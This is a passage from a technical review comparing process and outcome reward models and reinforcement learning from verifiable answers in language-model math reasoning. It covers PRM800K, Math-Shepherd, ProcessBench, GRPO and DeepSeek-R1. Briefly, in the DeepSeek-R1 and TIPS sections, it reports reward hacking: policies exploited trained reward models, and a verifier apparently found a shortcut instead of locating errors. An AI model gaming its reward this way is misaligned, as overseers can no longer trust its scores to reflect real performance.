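| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| RL on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions, then RL on final answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 |
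| Human solutions, then RL on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then RL on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 |

("RL" stands for reinforcement learning.)

In the first two rows, the model trained on answers alone got nearly as many final answers right as the one trained to imitate human solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of supervision per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But its reasoning was more often faulty. Uesato and colleagues contrast a trace error of 12.4%, the lowest they report for reinforcement learning directly on final answers, with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

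That contrast depends on where training started. The model with a 12.4% trace error began from the five-example prompt. When a model first learned from human solutions, reinforcement learning on final answers gave a trace error of 3.7%, about the same as with step labels. The trace errors are also imprecise, because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% counting only errors that both raters saw, and 22.8% counting errors that either rater saw. The differences among the models near 4% are therefore too small to interpret.

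Although the ORM was trained on final-answer labels, its predictions agreed more often with the human step labels. Averaged over all steps, they matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because a prediction made at the second step can't reflect a mistake in the fifth. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern for the final step alone. They suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer, and they caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

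This would explain why ORM scores were a better reward than the answer key the ORM learned from. For models that started from the prompt, switching from final-answer to ORM rewards cut the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. TIPS, a more recent method from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), relies on the same effect. Its reward model writes a verdict on every step and then one on the whole solution. Only the last verdict earns a reward during training, but the method uses the step verdicts as step labels.

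PRM rewards had no such advantage over ORM rewards. Models trained to imitate human solutions got 41.1% of final answers wrong when they gave a single answer without any selection. Adding reinforcement learning lowered this error to 35.0% with rewards based on final answers, 34.4% with PRM scores, and 31.2% with ORM scores. The PRM had learned from few labels, so this is weak evidence against step rewards in general.

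### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison of reward models with harder problems and many more labels. They fine-tuned a base version of GPT-4 to write one step per line, sampled solutions to problems from the MATH competition set, and had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral meaning technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said the project eventually recruited graduate students in mathematics and physics. After filtering, the dataset, PRM800K, had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

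Labelers stopped at the first negative step, which saves work and makes the comparison with outcome labels easier to interpret. Both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the only extra information in the step labels is where the first mistake occurs.

The researchers mostly picked solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had wrong final answers, since labeling an obvious blunder teaches the PRM little. They retrained the PRM as labels came in, so its mistakes determined what people labeled next, which is a form of active learning. As a result, only 14% of the labeled solutions reached the correct answer, although 73% of the labeled steps were correct.

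Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 MATH test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. For each problem, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions, and each reward model picked one. They also ran a transfer test on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per problem. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover college-level courses taken in high school, and the AMC mathematics contests. The MATH scores come from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues' conference version of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024). All are in percent:

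| Test | Problems | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All transfer tests | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

On MATH, the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as that number grew, as Cobbe's verifier had, but the PRM did not. The ORM transferred less well than its total suggests, because on all three AP exams it did worse than a majority vote, which needs no training.

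### The controlled comparison

The large PRM and ORM were trained on different solutions as well as different kinds of labels. Lightman and colleagues trained the ORM on 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM had, because PRM800K contained too few correct solutions to be suitable for training an ORM. To isolate the effect of the labels, they ran a smaller experiment with models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label the solutions.

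They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labeled the same solutions in three ways. They trained one reward model on step labels up to the first error, another on a single label for whether the large PRM accepted every step, and a third only on whether the final answer was right.

When each model picked from 500 solutions per problem, the one trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. The one trained on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions came second, clearly ahead of the one trained on final answers. So part of the usual gap between PRMs and ORMs comes from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which an ORM is trained to treat as correct. The rest comes from step labels showing where the first error is. Lightman said in his talk that this second part of the gap might close if the ORM had much more data.

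The often quoted 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency from active learning also comes from these small models. Lightman and colleagues estimated it from the slopes of two fitted lines, using labels from the large PRM rather than human labels. When they also retrained the model that selects the solutions, training became unstable and they saw no further benefit.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

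The DeepMind and OpenAI studies both compared reward models for picking solutions, and the PRM did better in both. In the DeepMind study, its error was 14.1%, against 14.8% for the outcome reward model, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems. People often summarize the DeepMind study as finding no difference between process and outcome supervision, and the OpenAI study as finding a large one. That summary of the DeepMind study relies on the similar error rates of 22.3% and 23.5%, which compare two ways of training the model that writes the solutions and don't involve a PRM.

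That lead was probably small because the study had relatively few step labels; OpenAI had about 80 times as many. Lightman and colleagues point out that in their own small-scale results, a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is the comparison that Uesato and colleagues made.

Difficulty should also matter, because outcome labels carry less information on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, failure is the expected result, and the label carries only 0.29 bits on average. If a failed attempt has ten steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, locating it adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. On an easy three-step problem the difference is much smaller. However, the PRM's advantage on MATH held across all levels of difficulty, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

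*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data covers enough of the possible solutions, reinforcement learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The paper concludes that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than the labels. But a polynomial factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 20-step problem would need 400 times as much data.

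### What OpenAI did not train

Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. They say this was deliberate, and that "process supervision" in their paper refers only to how they trained the reward model. The PRM, the ORM and majority voting all selected from the same 1,860 GPT-4 solutions per problem, so the rise from 69.6% to 78.2% comes entirely from better selection.

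The paper does not contain a solver trained on step rewards, but OpenAI's publicity gave the impression that it did. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) opens by announcing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and adds that the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Two months later, Lightman told an audience that the team had used the labels only for reward models, and that using them to train better solvers was an open question.

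The early guess that process rewards were behind o1 rested partly on this paper. The paper shows only that a PRM trained on human labels is good at picking correct solutions out of a large pool. It gives no evidence on whether training with PRM rewards makes a model write better solutions. o1 had also improved on single samples, where there is no pool to pick from.

### Later tests of the PRM's advantage

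The advantage has not always carried over to other models. Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and had it choose among eight solutions from a Qwen mathematics model. Its choices averaged 64.9% over seven tests, while a majority vote averaged 66.2%. Yet it was better at finding the first wrong step than PRMs they trained on machine-generated labels. It may have lost to the majority vote partly because it had learned from GPT-4's solutions and was now grading another model's. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model often reached right answers through flawed steps, and a PRM that marks down such solutions loses points on a test that counts only answers.

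In mathematics, Lee and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting models, using PRM800K, and the PRM was better at choosing among 16 solutions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, history and biology, the ORM did about as well as the PRM. Overall, a generative ORM, which writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict, did best, and the generative PRM did worst.

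Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to solution length. A PRM can reject a correct solution because of a false alarm at any step, so the risk grows with the number of steps. If it wrongly fails 2% of correct steps, it will fail 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 87% of correct hundred-step ones. An ORM makes one overall judgment, and in their data it held up better on longer solutions.

PRMs also have trouble with solutions that go wrong and recover, since their training treats the first error as final. In ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of solutions have a wrong step but a correct answer. PRMs did particularly badly on these, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones. But Lee and colleagues count rejecting such a solution as a failure, while Zhang and colleagues use such solutions to test whether PRMs detect the error. The labels don't distinguish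 a model that corrected its own mistake from one that reached the right answer by luck. The distinction is essential for a reasoning model that often tries an approach and then abandons it, but a PRM trained only up to the first error is poorly suited to making it.

Labeling errors are another possible explanation for the ordinary PRM's weaker results outside mathematics, in subjects such as law or history, and may matter more than the grading of steps itself. People labeled the steps in PRM800K, but a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labeled the steps for MMLU-Pro. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the PRM800K labels, the ordinary PRM's accuracy dropped sharply.

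## Step labels made without human graders

Human step labels are expensive, and even PRM800K covers only 12,000 problems. Checking a final answer against a key takes almost no effort, so most automatic methods use final answers to label the steps that led to them.

### Labeling a step by its completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, gave what became the standard recipe. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had a language model, the completer, finish the solution N times. They then counted how many completions reached the right answer:

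soft label = (completions with the right answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion has the right answer, otherwise 0.

This is called Monte Carlo estimation because it estimates a probability by random sampling. If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1, meaning "correct". A single success would give the same hard label. The soft label is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.17.

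Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step to label the steps of about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, then trained a PRM on the hard labels. When used to choose among 256 solutions to each MATH problem, the PRM beat an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on which of three models generated the solutions. On the easier GSM8K, its lead was at most 1.4 points.

The labels can be wrong in both directions. In the problem about the shop that sells 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, at 7 kilograms a bag, suppose a solution begins with "29 + 17 = 45". Seven of eight completions multiply 45 by 7 and answer 315. The eighth adds the bags again, gets 46, and reaches the right answer, 322. The false step therefore gets a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of "correct".

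On hard problems, the opposite mistake can happen, and a correct step gets labeled "incorrect". If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, all eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. Drawing 64 completions would lower that to 4%. But if the completer reaches the right answer from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, going from 8 completions to 64 raises the chance of labeling that step correct from 57% to almost 100%. Using a stronger completer has a similar tradeoff, because it reaches the right answer more often from both correct and wrong steps.

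### Searching for the first error

Labeling every step of a ten-step solution this way takes 80 completions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of completions needed in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find only the first error.

Suppose an eight-step solution has a wrong answer. OmegaPRM first tests the midpoint, and two of eight completions from step 4 succeed, so it searches for the error in the second half. Four of eight succeed from step 6, so the error must come later. None succeed from step 7, so step 7 is the first error. The search takes three tests and 24 completions, whereas testing every step would take 64. With k completions per test and M steps, the number of completions grows as k · log M instead of k · M.

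The search assumes that no completion recovers from an error and that at least one completion from every correct beginning succeeds. The first assumption fails in the potato example. If one completion happened to correct the false sum, the search would move on to the later steps and mark the wrong step as the error.

OmegaPRM also keeps its completions and searches them for errors too, building a tree of solutions with shared beginnings. It favors wrong completions from points where most others succeeded, for a similar reason to OpenAI's choice to have people label convincing wrong solutions. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Binary search alone reduces the work only fourfold on a 16-step solution, so most of this 75-fold gain presumably comes from reusing completions.

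The paper's main result is a rise in Gemini Pro's score on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%, using 64 samples per problem. A plain majority vote over the same number of samples gave 67.2%, so weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on the Math-Shepherd data added nothing.

### Correct steps and promising steps

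Human graders were asked whether a step is correct, which depends only on the step and the text before it. Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which also depends on which model finishes the solution. Reinforcement learning calls this chance the value of a position. A sound first step on a very hard problem has a low value, and would also get a low score from an ORM, while an arithmetic slip has a high value if the model usually corrects it.

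Zhang and colleagues argue that training on Monte Carlo labels therefore produces something closer to a value model than a PRM. Such a model can still help a program choose which of several half-finished solutions to continue, since the program should pick the one most likely to succeed. It is less useful for finding which step of a proof is wrong.

A soft label estimates a step's value directly, while a hard label is meant to show whether the step is correct, based only on whether success is possible. The evidence on which works better is mixed. In Luo and colleagues' test, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference until they removed unreliable examples, after which hard labels were clearly better. They also tried requiring more than one success in eight to label a step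 correct, and the results got worse as they raised the threshold.

### Testing the labels on ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures error finding directly, using 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as free of errors. Zheng and colleagues consulted up to five experts per solution, kept it only if three agreed, and discarded about 30% of solutions.

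A model taking the test has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b is its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

This is low if either accuracy is low. A model that approves every solution has a = 0 and scores zero.

Among solutions with the correct final answer, the experts also found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking only the final answer therefore becomes a less reliable way to judge the reasoning as problems get harder.

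Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team, used ProcessBench to compare sources of step labels. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on different data, and also had each PRM pick one of eight solutions on seven other tests:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
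| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The human labels were by far the best for finding errors and required the least data, but the Monte Carlo labels on Qwen's own data did slightly better at best-of-8. A majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four. No PRM beat the majority vote on average in the team's preliminary tests either.

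The gap in error finding was largest on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM with Qwen's Monte Carlo labels was actually ahead of the one with human labels, by 74.0 to 68.2. On OlympiadBench it scored 19.4, compared with 50.7, partly because it found fault with 59% of the error-free solutions. That is what one would expect from a PRM that has learned value, since even good work on an olympiad problem often leads nowhere. (The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite fault. It approved almost everything and located only 7% of the errors on OlympiadBench.)

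To clean up the Monte Carlo labels, Zhang and colleagues also had a 72-billion-parameter chat model judge every step. They kept a sample only if both methods put the first error in the same place or both found none. This consensus filtering kept about 40% of the samples, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000. The filtering probably works because the two methods fail for different reasons. If a completion happens to correct a wrong step and reach the right answer, the Monte Carlo label can be wrong, but this doesn't affect a judge that reads the step itself.

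The team's released 7B PRM, which relies on this filtering, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. It reached 67.6% at best-of-8, finally beating majority vote.

### Why best-of-N is a poor test of a PRM

Best-of-N evaluation can lower a PRM's score for rejecting right answers with flawed reasoning, and it rewards PRMs that miss the flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. Their PRM trained on human labels located 38% of the errors, and the original Math-Shepherd PRM located 14%. The team's own released models located 54% (7B) and 58% (72B), and no other open PRM they tested reached 50%.

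A PRM can also do well at best-of-N by acting as an ORM. Four of the open PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, such a PRM is mostly grading answers. Qwen's 72B ORM and 72B PRM scored nearly the same at best-of-8 (68.9% and 69.3%), but the ORM scored much lower on ProcessBench (38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM).

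When a strong model produces only eight candidates, they also differ little in quality. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten PRMs this way. Their average scores all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, although the PRMs differ greatly in how well they find errors. That spread is about the same size as the variation between repeated runs, so the ranking is very weak evidence of which PRM is better.

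Best-of-N is the right test for someone who only wants more correct answers, but a good result is weak evidence that a PRM scores individual steps accurately.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

The PRMs described so far read a step and output a number, with a fixed amount of computation for each judgment. Generative verifiers write out a check first, so they benefit from a chain of thought just as a model solving the problem does. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which such verifiers outperformed ones that output only scores. It also describes ThinkPRM, which used long chains of thought to match or beat ordinary PRMs trained on far more step labels.

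These verifiers learn by imitating written checks. ThinkPRM's developers had a stronger reasoning model write the checks, then filtered them using human step labels. For GenPRM, a similar verifier, the developers filtered the checks using Monte Carlo estimates. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports ProcessBench scores of 59.1 for the 14B ThinkPRM and 77.6 for the 32B GenPRM. ThinkPRM's score is only slightly higher than that of Qwen's 7B PRM trained on human labels, so writing out the reasoning does not guarantee a much better score.

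Rahman and colleagues replaced the filter with voting. They had a 32B model check each solution 16 separate times, without access to the correct answer, and took the majority verdict on every step. A 14B verifier trained on these labels scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from a single check and 66.4 when they came from a model that could see the correct answer. They think knowing the answer biases the labeler toward approving flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and rejecting sound steps in solutions that don't.

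The version that scored 67.5 outputs only its verdicts. Surprisingly, the version that explains each verdict scored lower, at 65.7, although it worked better as a reward when the team used both in reinforcement learning.

### Learning from answers alone, or without labels

TIPS, the method from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, rewards its verifier only for the verdict on the whole solution, but the step verdicts improve as well. This works because the verifier writes out a check before giving any verdict. In one example from the paper, a solution gives 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on the grounds that any positive number to the power 0 is 1. A small Qwen model writes in its check that the rule is backward here, and therefore rejects the answer. A reward for the correct final verdict then also reinforces the remark about the faulty step.

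The paper backs this up with a bound from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

Z is the written check, Y is the correctness of the steps, D is whether the solution is right, and R is what the model has computed before writing anything. The left side is how much information the check gives about the correctness of the steps. The right side is large when the outcome is hard to predict from R, the model's error rate Pₑ on outcomes is low, and the correctness of the steps nearly determines the outcome.

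TIPS raised a 4B reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 using 3,200 solutions labeled only as right or wrong. Training raised a 4B chat model's score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning, but by 0.7 points when it output only labels. The reasoning model's best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, another sign that this test reveals little about how well a model finds errors.

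The bound applies to the information in the written check and doesn't guarantee accurate step verdicts. In one run, an older 7B chat model kept getting better at judging outcomes while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The researchers suspect that it found a shortcut for spotting wrong solutions without locating the error. The gains were also smaller for agents that use tools, which can fail a task by leaving something out.

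Gadetsky and colleagues dispense even with answers. They insert a plus sign after each step they suppose correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and read off the probabilities that a language model gives to those signs. If the error is at step j, the score is

S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ log p⁺ₜ, summed over the steps t before j.

One method places several marked solutions in one prompt, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. It trains a PRM to propose error positions with high joint scores. Without a correction, the joint score can be misleadingly high when every solution has its error in the same position.

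Their 14B PRM averaged about 48 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same underlying model scored each solution separately. The PRM scored above Qwen's Monte Carlo PRM but below the one trained on human labels, though the models differ in size. At best-of-8, it matched a PRM trained on the same solutions with human labels. Its largest lead over majority voting, 6.9 points, came with a very weak 1B model and a tree search. Majority voting was much harder to beat with larger models.

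In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take on the repaired mistake itself. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for every step: a break probability α, that the step introduces an error into sound work, and a repair probability β, that it fixes an earlier error. If p is the probability that the work contains no unresolved error, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ · (1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) · βₜ.

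Suppose p is 0.95 before the solution incorrectly states that 29 + 17 = 45. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, p falls to about 0.20. If the next step corrects the sum, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.9, p rises to about 0.92. A label for the final answer trains the last value of p and, through this chain, also affects the estimates for earlier steps.

This method still uses some human step labels, a fifth of PRM800K, along with a larger set of outcome labels, and scores 65.8 on ProcessBench. With outcome labels alone, the score drops to 56.2, but average best-of-N accuracy barely changes, from 74.4% to 74.2%. This fits the distinction between value and correctness, since outcome labels are enough to pick good answers but human step labels still help find errors. Removing the repair probability lowers the ProcessBench score by only 1.3 points, as the task there is to find the first error and later repairs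 don't count.

### General models as step critics

A general model can also do the job without any special training, if the prompt asks it to check each step. Zhang and colleagues measured the 2024 models below, and the TIPS researchers measured GPT-5.4 and Claude in 2026:

| Model | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
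| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, is well ahead of two much newer general models, and still slightly ahead of the best TIPS verifier. One likely reason is that o1-mini always reasons at length, while the name GPT-5.4-Instruct suggests a mode that doesn't. The newer models' scores are probably well below what the best current models could do with long reasoning. But a reasoning model isn't automatically a good critic. Before TIPS training, the 4B reasoning model scored 3.5 points lower than the chat model of the same size.

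The solutions in ProcessBench are also short, averaging five to nine steps, and they come from ordinary chat and mathematics models. A large reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, trying an approach, abandoning it and starting again. A high ProcessBench score is therefore only weak evidence that a critic could reliably grade the steps in that kind of output.

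## Reinforcement learning from correct final answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) checks only the final answer and does not grade the steps of the long chain of thought that leads to it. OpenAI has not described the reward it used for o1 and o3, so the public evidence about this method comes mostly from DeepSeek and the groups that followed it.

One round of training has four steps:

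1. Draw a batch of questions with known answers.
2. Sample several responses to each question from the current policy.
3. Compare each final answer with the key, or run the code against tests.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the better responses become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The next round starts from the updated policy. Unlike STaR's rejection sampling, this loop also learns from the wrong responses.

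### Advantages and GRPO

The basic policy gradient weights each response by its reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, a routine success on an easy question counts as much as a rare success on a hard one. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline b(x), usually an estimate of the average reward on question x:

E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The difference r − b is called the advantage. A right answer has an advantage of 0.1 if the policy solves the question 90% of the time, and 0.9 if it solves it 10% of the time. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. The baseline's contribution averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1.

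Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the eventual reward at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this prediction is especially difficult with long chains of thought, because the model may later contradict what it wrote earlier.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples a group of G responses to the same question and compares their rewards with one another:

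Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight come out as follows:

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
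| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 of 8, or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the group teaches the model nothing.

The policy then maximizes, on average over questions,

(1/G) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here ρᵢ is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the developer makes several updates with the same samples. With ε = 0.2, a good response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, which keeps one batch from changing the policy too much. The last term penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model.

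GRPO's main benefit over PPO seems to be convenience. When DeepSeek compared them on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings but came close to GRPO after DeepSeek tuned one parameter.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. The prompt required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer in separately marked sections, but did not specify how to reason.

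DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. A program checked accuracy by matching the answer or running test cases, and the format reward was for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek used no trained reward model for answers or steps because it had found that policies exploit such models in long training runs.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, which makes 512 responses per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, whose scaling study is discussed below, put the training compute at 3.75% of that used to pretrain the base model.

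R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

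At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jumps to the new limit, yet it also describes the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer earns no accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably been discouraging the longest chains. DeepSeek did not report a comparison run that kept the old limit, so it is unclear how much of the 62-point gain depended on the change.

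Some reflection was also present before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses weren't necessarily more accurate.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that outcome rewards can produce a large reasoning model without step labels or fine-tuning on worked solutions. It doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of longer responses, because the two increased together.

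### From R1-Zero to R1

R1 used the same algorithm with several additions. After the cold-start fine-tuning, the first reinforcement learning stage added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of chain-of-thought words in the intended language. In a test on a distilled 7B model, this reward kept the language stable but slightly lowered coding performance.

DeepSeek also set the clipping parameter ε to 10 in this stage, far above the common value of 0.2. It reports that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

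After fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, DeepSeek ran a second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. It still used rule-based rewards for reasoning questions, but scored responses to other requests with two trained reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

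This last stage mostly changed how the model answered ordinary requests. Its score on ArenaHard, where a language model judges the quality of responses, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose by less than two points. R1-Zero did better than the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8% vs. 71.5%) and on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% vs. 78.8%). The extra stages therefore contributed much more to R1's quality as a product than to its reasoning.

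### Length bias and difficulty bias

Most versions of GRPO average the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Liu and colleagues showed that this creates a length bias. Suppose two wrong responses, one with 1,000 tokens and the other with 10,000, both have an advantage of −0.58. The penalty per token is ten times smaller in the longer one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. Among right answers, training reinforces short ones more strongly.

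*RL in Name Only* (2025) describes the same bias. In its related experiment with a simpler training method, models that learned from both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from right ones.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the division by response length and by the group's standard deviation. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was similar to GRPO's, but wrong responses were much shorter. Responses still grew longer as the reward rose, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. Liu and colleagues found the same length bias in five popular implementations of PPO, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it.

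It isn't clear whether this bias affected R1-Zero. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, but the version Liu and colleagues give does.

The second change in Dr. GRPO is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, in order to remove what is called difficulty bias. Groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives them more weight than they would otherwise have. *What Broke & Why* describes this as giving larger advantages to very easy and very hard questions than to those the model solves half the time, which is true of the one unusual response in a lopsided group but not of the group as a whole. Ignoring signs, the advantages in a group of eight add up to 5.3 if one response is right and 8 if four are. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. GRPO thus gives the lopsided group 66% as much weight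 as the balanced one, and Dr. GRPO gives it 44%.

Whether this is a flaw depends on how much one wants training to focus on hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 artificial questions, each with its own adjustable success rate. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, and its success rates changed relatively faster than Dr. GRPO's on questions near 0% or 100%. In a real language model, all questions share one set of parameters, so the simulation shows how the formulas distribute training across questions, but not which would produce a better model.

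### DAPO

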